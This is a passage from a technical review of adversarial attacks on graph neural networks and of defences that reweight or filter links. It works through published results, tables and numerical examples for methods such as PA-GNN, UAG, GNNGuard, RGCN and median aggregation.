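A one-parameter example shows how meta-learning differs from training on all graphs at once. Let the losses on two graphs be $4\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. Minimising their sum gives $\theta=0.2$. A single gradient step of size 0.1 corrects most of the error on the first graph, because its loss is steep, but much less of the error on the second. Meta-learning with one such step therefore gives $\theta=0.8$, close to the second graph's optimum of 1. After the step, the losses add up to 0.13, compared with 0.42 when starting from 0.2.

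### What PA-GNN achieved

Tang and colleagues built four test cases. For two of them, they cut Pubmed and a graph of Reddit threads into five parts each, poisoned one part and used the other four as clean graphs. The other two came from the review site Yelp, with businesses as nodes and links between businesses that share reviewers. The task is to tell restaurants from other businesses. Yelp-Small has a poisoned graph of Cleveland and clean graphs of three other cities, while Yelp-Large has a poisoned graph of Toronto and clean graphs of Charlotte and Phoenix. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and after Metattack has made changes equal in number to 20% of the genuine links. The similarity filter is Wu and colleagues' method, with cosine similarity for dense features.

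| Graph | Attack | GCN | GAT | Similarity filter | RGCN | PA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | none | 77.8 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 82.9 |
| Pubmed | 20% | 70.4 | 68.3 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| Reddit | none | 96.3 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 95.8 |
| Reddit | 20% | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 88.4 |
| Yelp-Small | none | 87.3 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| Yelp-Small | 20% | 72.2 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 75.7 | 77.7 |
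| Yelp-Large | none | 84.2 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| Yelp-Large | 20% | 80.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 82.7 |

PA-GNN was the most accurate model on all four attacked graphs. On Pubmed, though, it already led the GCN by five points without any attack, probably because only PA-GNN had also learned from labelled nodes in the four clean parts. The similarity filter's accuracy on Pubmed did not fall under attack, but it started nine points lower.

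The researchers also removed parts of the method and repeated the Reddit test. The table adds the plain GAT for comparison.

| Version | No attack | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PA-GNN | 95.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 84.5 |
| No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | 95.3 | 90.5 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Ordinary pre-training, then fine-tuning | 96.7 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| Joint training on all graphs | 96.6 | 88.6 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
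| No clean graphs | 77.1 | 71.2 | 64.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain GAT | 93.8 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 81.3 |

The penalty adds two or three points under attack, but only when combined with meta-learning. With ordinary pre-training, PA-GNN does about as well as a GAT trained without false links, which suggests that fine-tuning erases most of what the model learned from the penalty.

The version without clean graphs attacks the poisoned graph a second time and treats every link already there as genuine. Tang and colleagues blame its poor results on the false links that this mislabels. But it scored only 77.1% even when the graph contained no false links, so mislabelling can't be the whole explanation.

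PA-GNN was also tested against Nettack, a targeted attack, although it had learned to distrust links only from Metattack's examples. Nettack perturbed 500 nodes, and PA-GNN classified 79.6% correctly on Reddit and 82.3% on Yelp-Large. RGCN came second with 74.8% and 77.0%. Some of what PA-GNN learned therefore carries over to another attack. But the attacked nodes were spread over the training, validation and test sets, so about 50 of them were labelled training nodes. A real attacker who targets a single unlabelled node gives the network no such examples.

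### Clean relatives and unfamiliar attacks

The need for clean graphs seriously restricts the use of PA-GNN. The model multiplies every node's features by the same trained matrix, so the graphs must describe their nodes with the same list of features. The Yelp cities do, but Cora and Citeseer use different word lists, so neither could serve as practice for the other without a new set of features. The defender must also be sure that the practice graphs are clean, because any false link already in them counts as genuine in the loss, and training then raises its score.

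False links also differ from one attack to the next. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to detect them, found that a single added link does not stand out as an outlier, but larger numbers of added links often do. Added links are also easier to spot when the target is well connected. The detector therefore combines several methods, including outlier detection and a model that learns from small samples of the graph, most of which contain no false links. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random false link as more suspicious than a random genuine one, exceeded 0.8 on four attacks when it had no information about the type of attack, and was around 0.85 when it did. For targets with more than ten links, outlier detection alone had an AUC above 0.9.

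When false links are rare, a detector with an AUC of 0.8 can flag mostly genuine links. If the suspicion scores of genuine and false links follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 70% of the false links also flags 25% of the genuine ones. In a graph with one false link for every 20 genuine ones, about seven in eight flagged links would be genuine. This is a good reason to lower the weight of flagged links instead of deleting them.

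Training on several attacks might help a defence handle unfamiliar ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, for graphs whose nodes have text, such as the abstracts of papers. They attacked a clean citation graph with Metattack, Nettack and the min-max attack. They then showed GPT-4, a large language model, the texts of two linked nodes and asked for a relevance score from 1 to 6 with a short explanation. They used GPT-4's answers on 26,518 links to train a smaller model that can run on the defender's own computers. Asking GPT-4 about every possible pair of nodes in Pubmed would have cost about $9.72 million. On a new graph, the smaller model scores the existing links, and the method removes those with low scores. A separate predictor, trained on the smaller model's judgements, adds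 links that seem to be missing.

Zhang and colleagues report that this method, LLM4RGNN, consistently makes various graph neural networks more robust. In some cases, accuracy with 40% of the links perturbed was higher than on the clean graph. Undoing the attack could at best restore the clean-graph accuracy, so part of the gain must come from the language model's reading of the texts or from the added links. Feeding a language model's output into the node features instead gave only partial protection. Under Metattack at 20%, six models that did this lost 23.1 points on average, while a plain GCN lost 35.5.

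However, the way Zhang and colleagues chose the training data limits what the smaller model can learn about attacks. They kept only the false links that GPT-4 scored 1 to 3 and the genuine links that it scored 4 to 6. This removes GPT-4's mistakes, but it also removes every false link between papers on related subjects. The smaller model therefore learns to judge relevance, much as GNNGuard measures similarity, and is never trained on the false links that are hardest to recognise.

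Some methods learn link scores without a clean graph. LEO, from *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), trains on the attacked graph and scores every link. The defender then removes the lowest-scoring links before training a GCN, an RGCN or another model. According to the paper, removing these links also helps on heterophilous graphs, where GNNGuard's rule works less well.

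### UAG: weights from the network's own doubts

*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces UAG, which builds on the observation that a network makes more mistakes on nodes it is uncertain about. Separate GCNs estimate two kinds of uncertainty for every node, and the classifying network uses these estimates as trust scores.

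Model uncertainty is doubt about the trained parameters. UAG estimates it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same GCN many times and switches off a random selection of its parts on each run, including whole links. If the predictions hardly change, the network is fairly certain. The measure is the variance of the predicted class probabilities over $T$ runs:

$$U_M=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2$$

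In a two-class task, a node with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 for one class has a variance of 0.0025, while a node with 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2 has a variance of 0.095.

Data uncertainty is doubt that comes from the graph. Feng and colleagues base it on node diversity, the number of different classes within two steps of a node. Attacks tend to raise this number, and the researchers found that accuracy falls as it rises, on both clean and attacked graphs. But the classes of most nodes are unknown, so UAG trains another GCN to predict diversity. On labelled nodes, this GCN is trained on the number of distinct classes among the labelled neighbours in the *clean* graph, and on the other nodes, with a loss that encourages nearby nodes to have similar predictions.

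A node's trust score falls exponentially with either uncertainty $U$:

$$t_u=\exp(-\zeta\,U_u),\qquad \zeta=a\,\exp\big(-b\cdot\text{Range}(U)\big)$$

Range is the distance between the first and third quartiles of the uncertainty over all nodes. It is meant to compensate for attacks that change the scale of the uncertainty everywhere. Feng and colleagues got good results with $a=15$ and $b=2.5$. If the range is 0.04, $\zeta$ is 13.6, and the two nodes in the example get trust scores of 0.97 and 0.28. Each node gets one score from the model and one from the data, and keeps the lower. Each link then gets the lower score of its two ends.

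RGCN also uses an exponential of an uncertainty, but its first-layer variances don't change when a link is added after training. UAG's estimates come from GCNs that aggregate over the attacked graph, so a false link can change them immediately. UAG's weights depend on the uncertainty at both ends of a link, while RGCN's depend only on the sender's.

This last difference is of limited help to the attacked node. If the target is more uncertain than all its neighbours, the minimum rule gives every incoming message the target's own trust score, including the message from the target to itself. In the first worked example, a false link moved the weighted sum from +0.400 to −0.161. Multiplying every message by a trust score of 0.28 changes that sum to −0.045, which still has the wrong sign. Lower weights around the target mainly protect its neighbours from its distorted vector. The target benefits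 only if the false neighbour is more uncertain than it is.

A successful attack also does not always make the prediction for the target uncertain. In Wu and colleagues' one-node experiment, the GCN predicted the wrong class with near certainty. If dropout hardly changes such a prediction, model uncertainty is low and the target's messages keep nearly full weight.

Feng and colleagues compared UAG with a GCN, a GAT and RGCN on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed under randomly added links, Metattack and DICE, which removes links within classes and adds links between them. Their accuracy curves show UAG staying above RGCN under random links, with a similar pattern for the other attacks. Using both uncertainties usually worked better than using one. The GAT and RGCN lost a lot of accuracy under DICE, but DICE raises node diversity by design, so it suits UAG's measure particularly well. Feng and colleagues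 did not test a targeted attack such as Nettack.

In another experiment, all links had the same fixed weight, and accuracy under random attack fell less when that weight was low. So some of UAG's advantage may come from relying less on neighbours in general rather than from identifying the false ones. UAG also benefits from using clean-graph diversity during training, which a defender facing a poisoning attack may not have.

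### When the false neighbour is certain

A newer method uses uncertainty in a simpler way. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Structure Learning*, add it to methods that learn a new set of link weights. Their module, UnGSL, first trains such a method in the ordinary way and computes the entropy $u_j$ of each node's class probabilities, which is high if the probabilities are nearly equal. It then trains again, with each link weight from node $j$ to node $i$ multiplied by

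$$\psi(e^{-u_j}-\varepsilon_i),\qquad \psi(x)=\begin{cases}\tau/(1+e^{-x}) & x\ge 0\\ \beta & x<0\end{cases}$$

The model learns a separate threshold $\varepsilon_i$ for each receiving node $i$. With $\tau=2$, the value that Han and colleagues used, a neighbour above the threshold gets a factor between 1 and about 1.46, and one below it gets the constant $\beta$. The two directions of a link can have different weights, so an uncertain node can use information from a confident one without passing its uncertainty back.

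UnGSL improved six existing methods by an average of 2.07% across seven graphs. Setting $\beta$ to a small positive number worked better than setting it to 0, so even uncertain neighbours carry useful information. When the researchers added random links to Cora, equal in number to 80% of its original links, UnGSL raised the accuracy of one method, IDGL, from 73.1% to 75.3%. They did not test links chosen by an attacker.

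The main weakness of uncertainty as a trust score is that entropy, like RGCN's variance, measures doubt about the node and not about the link. An attacker who chooses the links can therefore add a false neighbour that gets more weight than a genuine one. Suppose a paper on neural networks has a threshold of 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A genuine neighbour with an ambiguous text has class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so $e^{-u}$ is 0.51 and its factor is 0.1. A false neighbour that is plainly a theory paper has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so $e^{-u}$ is 0.82 and its factor is 1.06, more than ten times as large. Better calibration, which makes a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, would not change this.

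*Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses uncertainty differently. It trains a graph neural network alongside a model that uses only node features, and passes only the network's most reliable predictions to that model. The feature-only model makes the final classifications, so links an attacker adds after training have no effect on them.

Attackers can also manipulate confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes a node's links to raise or lower a trained GCN's confidence without changing its predicted class. The attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average and kept the class the same in all 100 trials. Even random changes to the node's links lowered confidence by 0.24. An attacker might use such changes to reduce the weight that UAG or UnGSL gives an honest neighbour, although Dang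 and colleagues did not test trust weights.

Raising confidence was less reliable. Dang and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for five calibration methods on four graphs. The attack increased the error in 13 of 20 cases. With CaGCN, the error rose from 0.019 to 0.053 on Cora, but with DCGC, which calibrates a network by adjusting its link weights, it did not rise on any of the four graphs.

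## What happens when the attacker knows how trust is computed?

Most of the tests described so far used transfer attacks, which the attacker computes against an undefended GCN. An attacker who knows how the defence scores links can look for false links that score well. Against such attacks, RGCN and GNNGuard lose much of the advantage reported in their original papers.

### Why transfer attacks overstate robustness

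A model's robustness at budget $\Delta$ is its accuracy on the worst graph that an attacker could produce:

$$R(\Delta)=\min_{\hat A}\ \text{accuracy}\big(f,\hat A\big)\quad\text{with at most }\Delta\text{ changed links}$$

Nobody can check every altered graph. Cora-ML has nearly four million pairs of nodes, so there are almost eight trillion ways to change just two of them. An attack finds one altered graph, and the model's accuracy on that graph is at least $R(\Delta)$, usually more. Every attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one. (A lower bound takes a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm.)

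Transfer attacks tend to be weak because they are optimised against a model without the defence. Suppose that an attacker can link a neural-networks paper to either of two theory papers. One has a message of −2.0 and no words in common with the target, and the other has a message of −1.5 and several words in common. The first does more harm to a GCN, so an attacker using a transfer attack chooses it. GNNGuard then removes that link and the change is wasted, although a link to the second paper might have succeeded.

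An attack can lose strength even when it is transferred between undefended models. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes PR-BCD, a gradient attack built for large graphs, which computes its changes against a GCN. When the attacked model was also a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings. Against three other architectures, it no longer beat FGA, a simpler attack that changes the links with the most harmful gradients in a single step.

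Against defended models, the benchmark's simple baseline attack, L¹D-RND, often did more harm than its most elaborate attacks. L¹D-RND uses no gradients and picks false neighbours by their degrees and features. On Pubmed, with one changed link per target, it made GNNGuard misclassify 6.5% of the targets under evasion, compared with 2.5% to 4.3% for the other six attacks. Across all tests of defended models on homophilous graphs, it was the most harmful of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The benchmark paper cites this as a reason to doubt recent progress in attacks. It is also a reason to doubt the defences' scores, since attacks optimised against a GCN often did less harm than one that used no optimisation.

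### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences from major conferences and journals and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They sorted the defences by approach and selected seven that covered the whole range, usually taking the most cited in each category. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported the results for all of them.

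Two of the seven defences, RGCN and GNNGuard, weight links during aggregation, using variance and similarity respectively, as described earlier. A third, Soft-Median-GDC, replaces the weighted mean with a smooth version of the median. The Jaccard filter, GNN-SVD and Pro-GNN change the graph itself. The last, GRAND, trains on many copies of the graph with features randomly deleted and rewards predictions that are consistent across the copies.

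The researchers attacked each defence on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using five splits of the data. They ran both targeted and global attacks, each as poisoning and as evasion. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all links, and targeted attacks could change up to twice as many links as the target had. The attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and every part of the defence. The researchers also retuned each defence and the undefended GCN, so that poor settings couldn't explain a bad result and the baseline was as strong as it could reasonably be.

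To compare results over many budgets, they used the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. If $c(b)$ is accuracy under attack at budget $b$, and $a$ is the accuracy of the features-only network, the area is

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to $a$. Accuracy below $a$ earns nothing, because the defender would then do better to discard the links. For example, let $a$ be 60% and let a model start at 85%. If its accuracy falls in a straight line and reaches 60% when the attacker has changed 10% of the links, the area is ½ × 10 × 25, or 125. If it reaches 60% at 5% of the links, the area is 62.5, although the two models are equally accurate on the clean graph.

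On average, the defences were about 40% less robust to the adaptive attacks than to non-adaptive ones. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN. The non-adaptive attacks in this comparison were stronger than those in most papers on defences, so the gap between adaptive results and published ones may be even wider.

GNN-SVD did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the links, and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% of them after training. The other six defences and the undefended GCN ended up close together, with accuracies between roughly 72% and 78% under the poisoning attack, so at this budget RGCN and GNNGuard were each within about six points of the GCN.

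Targeted attacks did far more damage. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), which introduces the RUNG defence, reports the accuracy of older defences on Cora-ML targets under an adaptive attack. The budget is again a percentage of the target's number of links, so a 20% budget allows one change for a target with five links.

| Defence | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
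|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 100%, GNNGuard classified 14% of the targets correctly. Zhang and Zitnik reported 70.5% at the same relative budget after transferring Nettack's changes to the defended network. The two tests used different versions of Cora and probably different kinds of target, so the 56-point drop can't all be attributed to the attacker's knowledge. But those differences seem unlikely to explain most of it.

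GNNGuard keeps a small lead over RGCN from the 50% budget onwards. At 50%, the figures vary by about 12 points for GNNGuard and 8 for RGCN, so the lead there is uncertain. At larger budgets, both defences fail on nearly every target. The RUNG paper concludes that many existing defences are not significantly more robust than undefended models under these attacks on both Cora-ML and Citeseer.

### How the attacks find the right links

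Adaptive attacks use existing search methods, such as projected gradient descent, but the attacker computes the harm on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues also replaced the standard training loss as the attack's objective, because a higher loss does not always mean more mistakes. For a single target, their attack tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

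An attacker who minimises the average of this margin over a whole test set wastes part of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Lowering one such node's margin from −5 to −6 reduces the total by 1 but changes no prediction. Lowering another node's margin from 0.2 to −0.2 flips a prediction but reduces the total by only 0.4. A remedy from earlier work is to pass each margin through tanh, which flattens out for large positive and negative numbers. The first change then reduces the total by less than 0.0001 and the second by 0.39, so the attacker gains more by changing the node that can still be flipped.

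A direct gradient attack is enough against RGCN. The weight $e^{-\gamma v}$ is smooth, so the gradient for a possible new link automatically accounts for it. In the earlier example, an honest message of +1 outweighed a false one of −5 because the false one had a variance of 2. An attacker who ignores the variance would consider a false message of −2 less harmful, but if its variance is 0.1, it contributes −1.81 and the sum falls to −0.90. The gradient on the defended model points to the sender of the −2 message, so the attacker doesn't need a separate rule for finding low variances.

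GNNGuard ignores links whose cosine similarity is below 0.1, which makes it harder to attack with gradients. A possible link just below this cut-off has no effect on the output, even if its similarity rises very slightly, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which changes would help. The published code also leaves the similarity calculation out of the gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching off such filters, or replacing them with smooth versions, while searching for harmful links, then testing the chosen links on the complete defence. For targeted attacks, they also used a slower method that needs no gradients. At each step, it tries every possible change of one link and makes the one that hurts the target most.

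The attacker looks for a false neighbour with features like the target's. In the earlier GNNGuard example, raising the false neighbour's cosine similarity from 0.1 to 0.6 increases its weight from 0.05 to 0.225 and changes the weighted sum from +0.32 to −0.13, so the model misclassifies the target. Such neighbours aren't rare in Cora, because its seven topics are all branches of machine learning. A paper on the theory of learning can easily share a good part of its vocabulary with a paper on neural networks. The attacker needs only a few such papers and has some 2,700 to choose from.

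This restriction can make an attack harder without preventing it. Papers with similar words usually send similar messages, so a false neighbour that passes the similarity test tends to do less harm than the most extreme one available, and the attacker may need more such neighbours.

Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to produce a first working attack on the Jaccard filter. For such filters, they generally advise attackers to search only among links that the filter lets through. GNN-SVD took them about three days because the gradients of its graph-simplifying step are very unstable. They replaced that step with an approximation that weights each possible change by how much of it would survive the simplification.

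At first, links chosen to poison Pro-GNN worked only if the defender happened to train with the same random starting numbers, which no attacker could expect. The researchers solved this by training several copies of the model and picking one at random for each step of the search, so that the chosen links would harm any of them. For poisoning in general, they found it much more effective to follow the effect of each change through the whole training process, as Metattack does, than to reuse changes from an evasion attack. Combining Metattack's meta-gradients with projected gradient descent often gave the best results.

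### Deleting links

An attacker can also delete honest links, which no trust score can restore.

Suppose a neural-networks paper's own words are slightly misleading, so its message is −0.1, and it has the three honest neighbours from the first worked example, with messages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The plain average is +0.35, which gives the right topic. If the attacker deletes all three links, only the −0.1 remains and the paper gets the wrong topic. This attack uses a budget of 100% and adds no false link that a defence could detect. It won't succeed on every target, but Kipf and Welling's results without citations suggest that the links decide the outcome for many papers.

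A strict defence can even reduce the number of links the attacker has to delete. If two of the three honest neighbours share so few words with the target that their cosines fall below GNNGuard's cut-off, the defence removes those links, and the attacker has to delete only the third. Accuracy on a clean graph therefore does not fully show the harm from distrusting honest links, because a node with one trusted neighbour left may still be classified correctly until an attacker deletes that link.

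Similarity rules target added links. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that several defences were developed by studying the links from a single attack, often Nettack. Once a rule makes additions less effective, deletions become relatively more attractive to an attacker, and a defence tested mainly against additions may not stop them. Entropy Defense tries to replace missing links, but Lai and Zhou tested that step by deleting links at random. An attacker who knew the method could choose deletions that it would repair badly.

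### Injecting nodes that resemble their targets

A structural attacker must find a suitable false neighbour among existing nodes. In many real networks it is easier to create new nodes, for example by opening accounts or posting reviews, and the attacker can then choose their features as well as their links. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies such injection attacks. The attacker adds a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links, and every feature value must stay within the original graph's range. The attack takes place after training, and the attacker doesn't know the graph neural network's design or parameters.

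Chen and colleagues first prove that, for a simplified network without a defence, injection can do at least as much harm as changing links, with an equal or smaller budget. The attacker can replace any false link between nodes $u$ and $v$ with a new node $w$, linked to both, whose features are set so that $u$'s prediction changes by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust the features of $w$ to do more damage.

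Those adjustments also make the new node easy to detect. In the setting of Chen and colleagues' proof, each step of the search lowers the cosine similarity between $w$ and the target or leaves it unchanged, and the node's features become less typical of that neighbourhood. They prove that a defence which removes links between sufficiently dissimilar nodes then makes injecting nodes *less* harmful than changing links. In their experiments, ordinary injection attacks did little damage to defences based on GNNGuard's rule.

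Their solution is to include similarity in the attacker's goal. The attacker minimises

$$\ell_{\text{atk}}-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\text{inj}}}\cos\Big(x_w,\ \sum_{j\in N^*(w)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_w}}\Big)$$

where $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes and $N^*(w)$ contains the neighbours of $w$. The cosine measures how well a new node's features fit those of the nodes around it. The number $\lambda$ sets how much harm the attacker is willing to give up for a better fit. Chen and colleagues call this the harmonious adversarial objective.

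Suppose, for example, that every node has two features, both between −2 and 2, and that the class depends on the sign of the first minus the second. The target and its two honest neighbours all have features (1, 0), so each contributes +1. An injected node with features (−2, 2) contributes −4, so one is enough to flip the target's class in a plain average, but its cosine with the target is −0.71, so a similarity rule removes it. An injected node with features (1, 2) has a cosine of 0.45, well above GNNGuard's cut-off, but it contributes only −1, so the attacker needs four of them to flip the same average.

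Chen and colleagues tested their objective on 38 defended and undefended models and six graphs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best similarity-based defence under one of their global attacks, with and without the similarity term. The fourth column shows the most robust models they could build, which combined defences with layer normalisation (rescaling each node's vector to a standard size) and adversarial training. The last column shows a network that ignores the links. Computers is a graph of products that customers buy together.

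| Graph | Similarity defence, no attack | Ordinary injection | Injection with similarity term | Most robust models, same attack | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 42.2 | 76.9 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8 | 67.0 | 45.6 | 64.3 | 52.5 |

When the attack included the similarity term, the best similarity-based defence did worse than the features-only network on all four graphs, so a defender would have done better to ignore the links. The most robust models did better, but on Computers they beat the features-only network by only half a point.

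Targeted attacks gave similar results. On a graph of Reddit posts, the best similarity-based defence scored 92.4% against one attack without the term and 46.8% with it. The features-only network scored 70.7%.

The similarity term strengthens injection most against defences that rely on similarity. Against an undefended GCN, the attack does somewhat less harm as $\lambda$ grows. Averaged over all the models on Cora, adding the term to the attack in the table lowered accuracy by only three points, from 61.1% to 58.1%. For most of this work, Chen and colleagues used their own faster versions of GNNGuard's rule, because the released code was too slow for large graphs.

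### Later tests of GNNGuard

Two recent studies rate GNNGuard more highly. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) re-tested defences on graphs whose nodes carry text, using modern language models to turn the text into features. It reports that GNNGuard, which it calls underrated, did surprisingly well with these features. This makes sense because GNNGuard bases trust on similarity. Two papers on the same subject can look unrelated in Cora's word lists if they use different words, but a language model can give them similar features. Better features should therefore leave the attacker with fewer convincing false neighbours and help GNNGuard keep more of the genuine links, although they can't restore a deleted link.

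The same study found a trade-off in which models resisted either changes to the text or changes to the links, but not both. A similarity rule is vulnerable to changes to the text, because it uses the text to judge the links. An attacker who can rewrite a false neighbour's text has much the same power as one who injects a node. In the study's tests, systems built around large language models lost more accuracy than graph neural networks when the attacker had poisoned the training data. Adding existing robust designs to these systems did not remove the trade-off.

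*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) ranked GNNGuard first, but all its attacks were transfer attacks except a version of PR-BCD that computes its changes directly on the defended model. It reports only marginal differences between this version and ordinary PR-BCD, which seems to contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues.

The two findings may be compatible. A standard gradient attack on a defended model is only the start of an adaptive attack. If the defence has a hard cut-off, or code that blocks gradients, the attack gets little useful information and may do no better than a transferred one. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around this by modifying the defence during the search. The benchmark paper explicitly excludes attacks designed around a defence's central mechanism, so its ranking doesn't show how GNNGuard would fare against one.

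### How much does a real attacker know?

The benchmark paper defends this choice on practical grounds. In its setting, neither side knows the other's model or strategy, although the attacker has the training data and the labels. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept part of the argument, noting that transfer attacks matter for security because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. For example, a fraudster who opens false accounts at a bank does not usually have the parameters of the bank's fraud detector.

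Transfer results measure protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or hasn't reacted to it. That protection can be considerable. GNNGuard had low error rates in the 2026 benchmark, which is useful to anyone whose attackers use published tools without adapting them.

Even then, the results depend heavily on which attack the testers transfer. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) also withholds the model from the attacker. Under the SPEIT attack, RGCN classified 79.9% of one full test set correctly, compared with 65.7% for a GAT with GNNGuard's rule and 59.5% for a GCN with layer normalisation. Zhang and Zitnik's targeted test on Cora ranked GNNGuard above RGCN. A defender who relied on either test alone could easily choose the wrong method for the attack they later faced.

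Attackers can also do a lot with partial knowledge, which weakens the argument that they won't know how the defence works. Chen and colleagues' attacker never saw the defended network. It computed every injected node on an ordinary three-layer GCN, with the similarity term added. It assumed only that some defences judge links by similarity, which anyone can learn from the published literature. The attacker doesn't even need to be sure which defence is in use, because the similarity term only slightly weakens the attack on an undefended model.

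Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that links chosen to defeat one defence sometimes defeat others. They therefore published the altered graphs from their attacks as a quick test for new defences. A developer can train a model on these graphs, or apply a trained model to them, without designing an attack. This only tests whether existing attacks transfer to the new defence, so a good score is weak evidence of robustness, though a bad score is enough to show that the defence is vulnerable. They recommend the test as a first check before an attack built for the specific defence, and argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

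## Which ways of weighting neighbours hold up better, and why?

A few defences clearly outperform an undefended GCN even under adaptive attack. The most successful weighting rules give a message less weight the further it is from the other messages, or from the node's own vector, so an attacker gains little by sending an extreme one. RGCN and GNNGuard have no such rule, so a message can grow without losing weight.

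### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far. If a node has $n$ honest messages $x$ and the attacker adds $m$ false messages $\tilde x$, the breakdown point of an aggregation function $f$ is

$$\epsilon(f)=\min_m\Big\{\frac{m}{n+m}\;:\;\sup_{\tilde x}\big|f(x,\tilde x)-f(x)\big|=\infty\Big\}$$

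The breakdown point of an aggregation function is the smallest fraction of false messages that can shift its output arbitrarily far. For a mean it is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible value, because one unbounded message is enough. For a median it is 1/2. No useful function can do better, since a false majority could pass for the honest one.

A small fixed weight doesn't raise the breakdown point. If a defence multiplies a false message by 0.01, a message of −2 contributes −0.02, but a message of −200 contributes −2. The contribution $w(x)\,x$ stays bounded only if the weight falls at least as fast as $1/|x|$ as $|x|$ grows.

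RGCN's variance weights fail this test because they ignore the mean. Suppose someone multiplies a node's features by $s$. RGCN's ReLU can set a variance $v$ to exactly zero, and if the mean $\mu$ is positive, the weight then stays at 1 and the contribution grows without limit as $s$ increases. Where the mean and variance are both positive, they grow by the same factor, and with RGCN's usual settings the contribution is $s\mu\,e^{-sv}$, which shrinks towards zero for large $s$.

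Cosine weights fail because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the feature vectors. In the earlier injection example, a false node with features (1, 2) had a cosine of 0.45 with its target and contributed −1. A false node with features (10, 20) would have the same cosine but contribute −10.

Attackers can't send arbitrarily large messages in a structural attack, because they have to choose among existing nodes, and Cora's features are all 0 or 1. A low breakdown point therefore shows only that the aggregation itself doesn't limit the damage. A high breakdown point doesn't prove safety either, because an attacker can still shift a median a long way within the range of the clean messages.

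### Replacing the mean

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, blame the weighted mean for the GCN's vulnerability. They trained a two-layer GCN and found the exact worst case by trying every possible change of one link at every node. Adding a single link could change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes in Cora and 84.7% in Citeseer. One of these Cora nodes had degree 12 and a two-step neighbourhood entirely of its own class. Deleting one link was enough for only about 14% of nodes on either graph, and never worked where adding one had failed.

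To fix this, they replace the mean with a median, taken separately in each dimension, and leave the rest of the network as it is. They also tried a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest 45% of the values and averages the rest. Accuracy on clean graphs hardly changed. On Cora, the GCN scored 86.6%, the median 87.0% and the trimmed mean 87.2%.

For the attack, they ran Nettack against 1,000 random test nodes with one to five changes each, after training. Their robustness score multiplies the accuracy at each budget by the number of changes and adds up the results, so a perfect defence scores 15. These are the scores under direct attack:

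| Graph | GCN | RGCN | Jaccard filter | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.89 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | 2.95 | 3.03 | 4.32 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 2.02 | 3.16 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Pubmed | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

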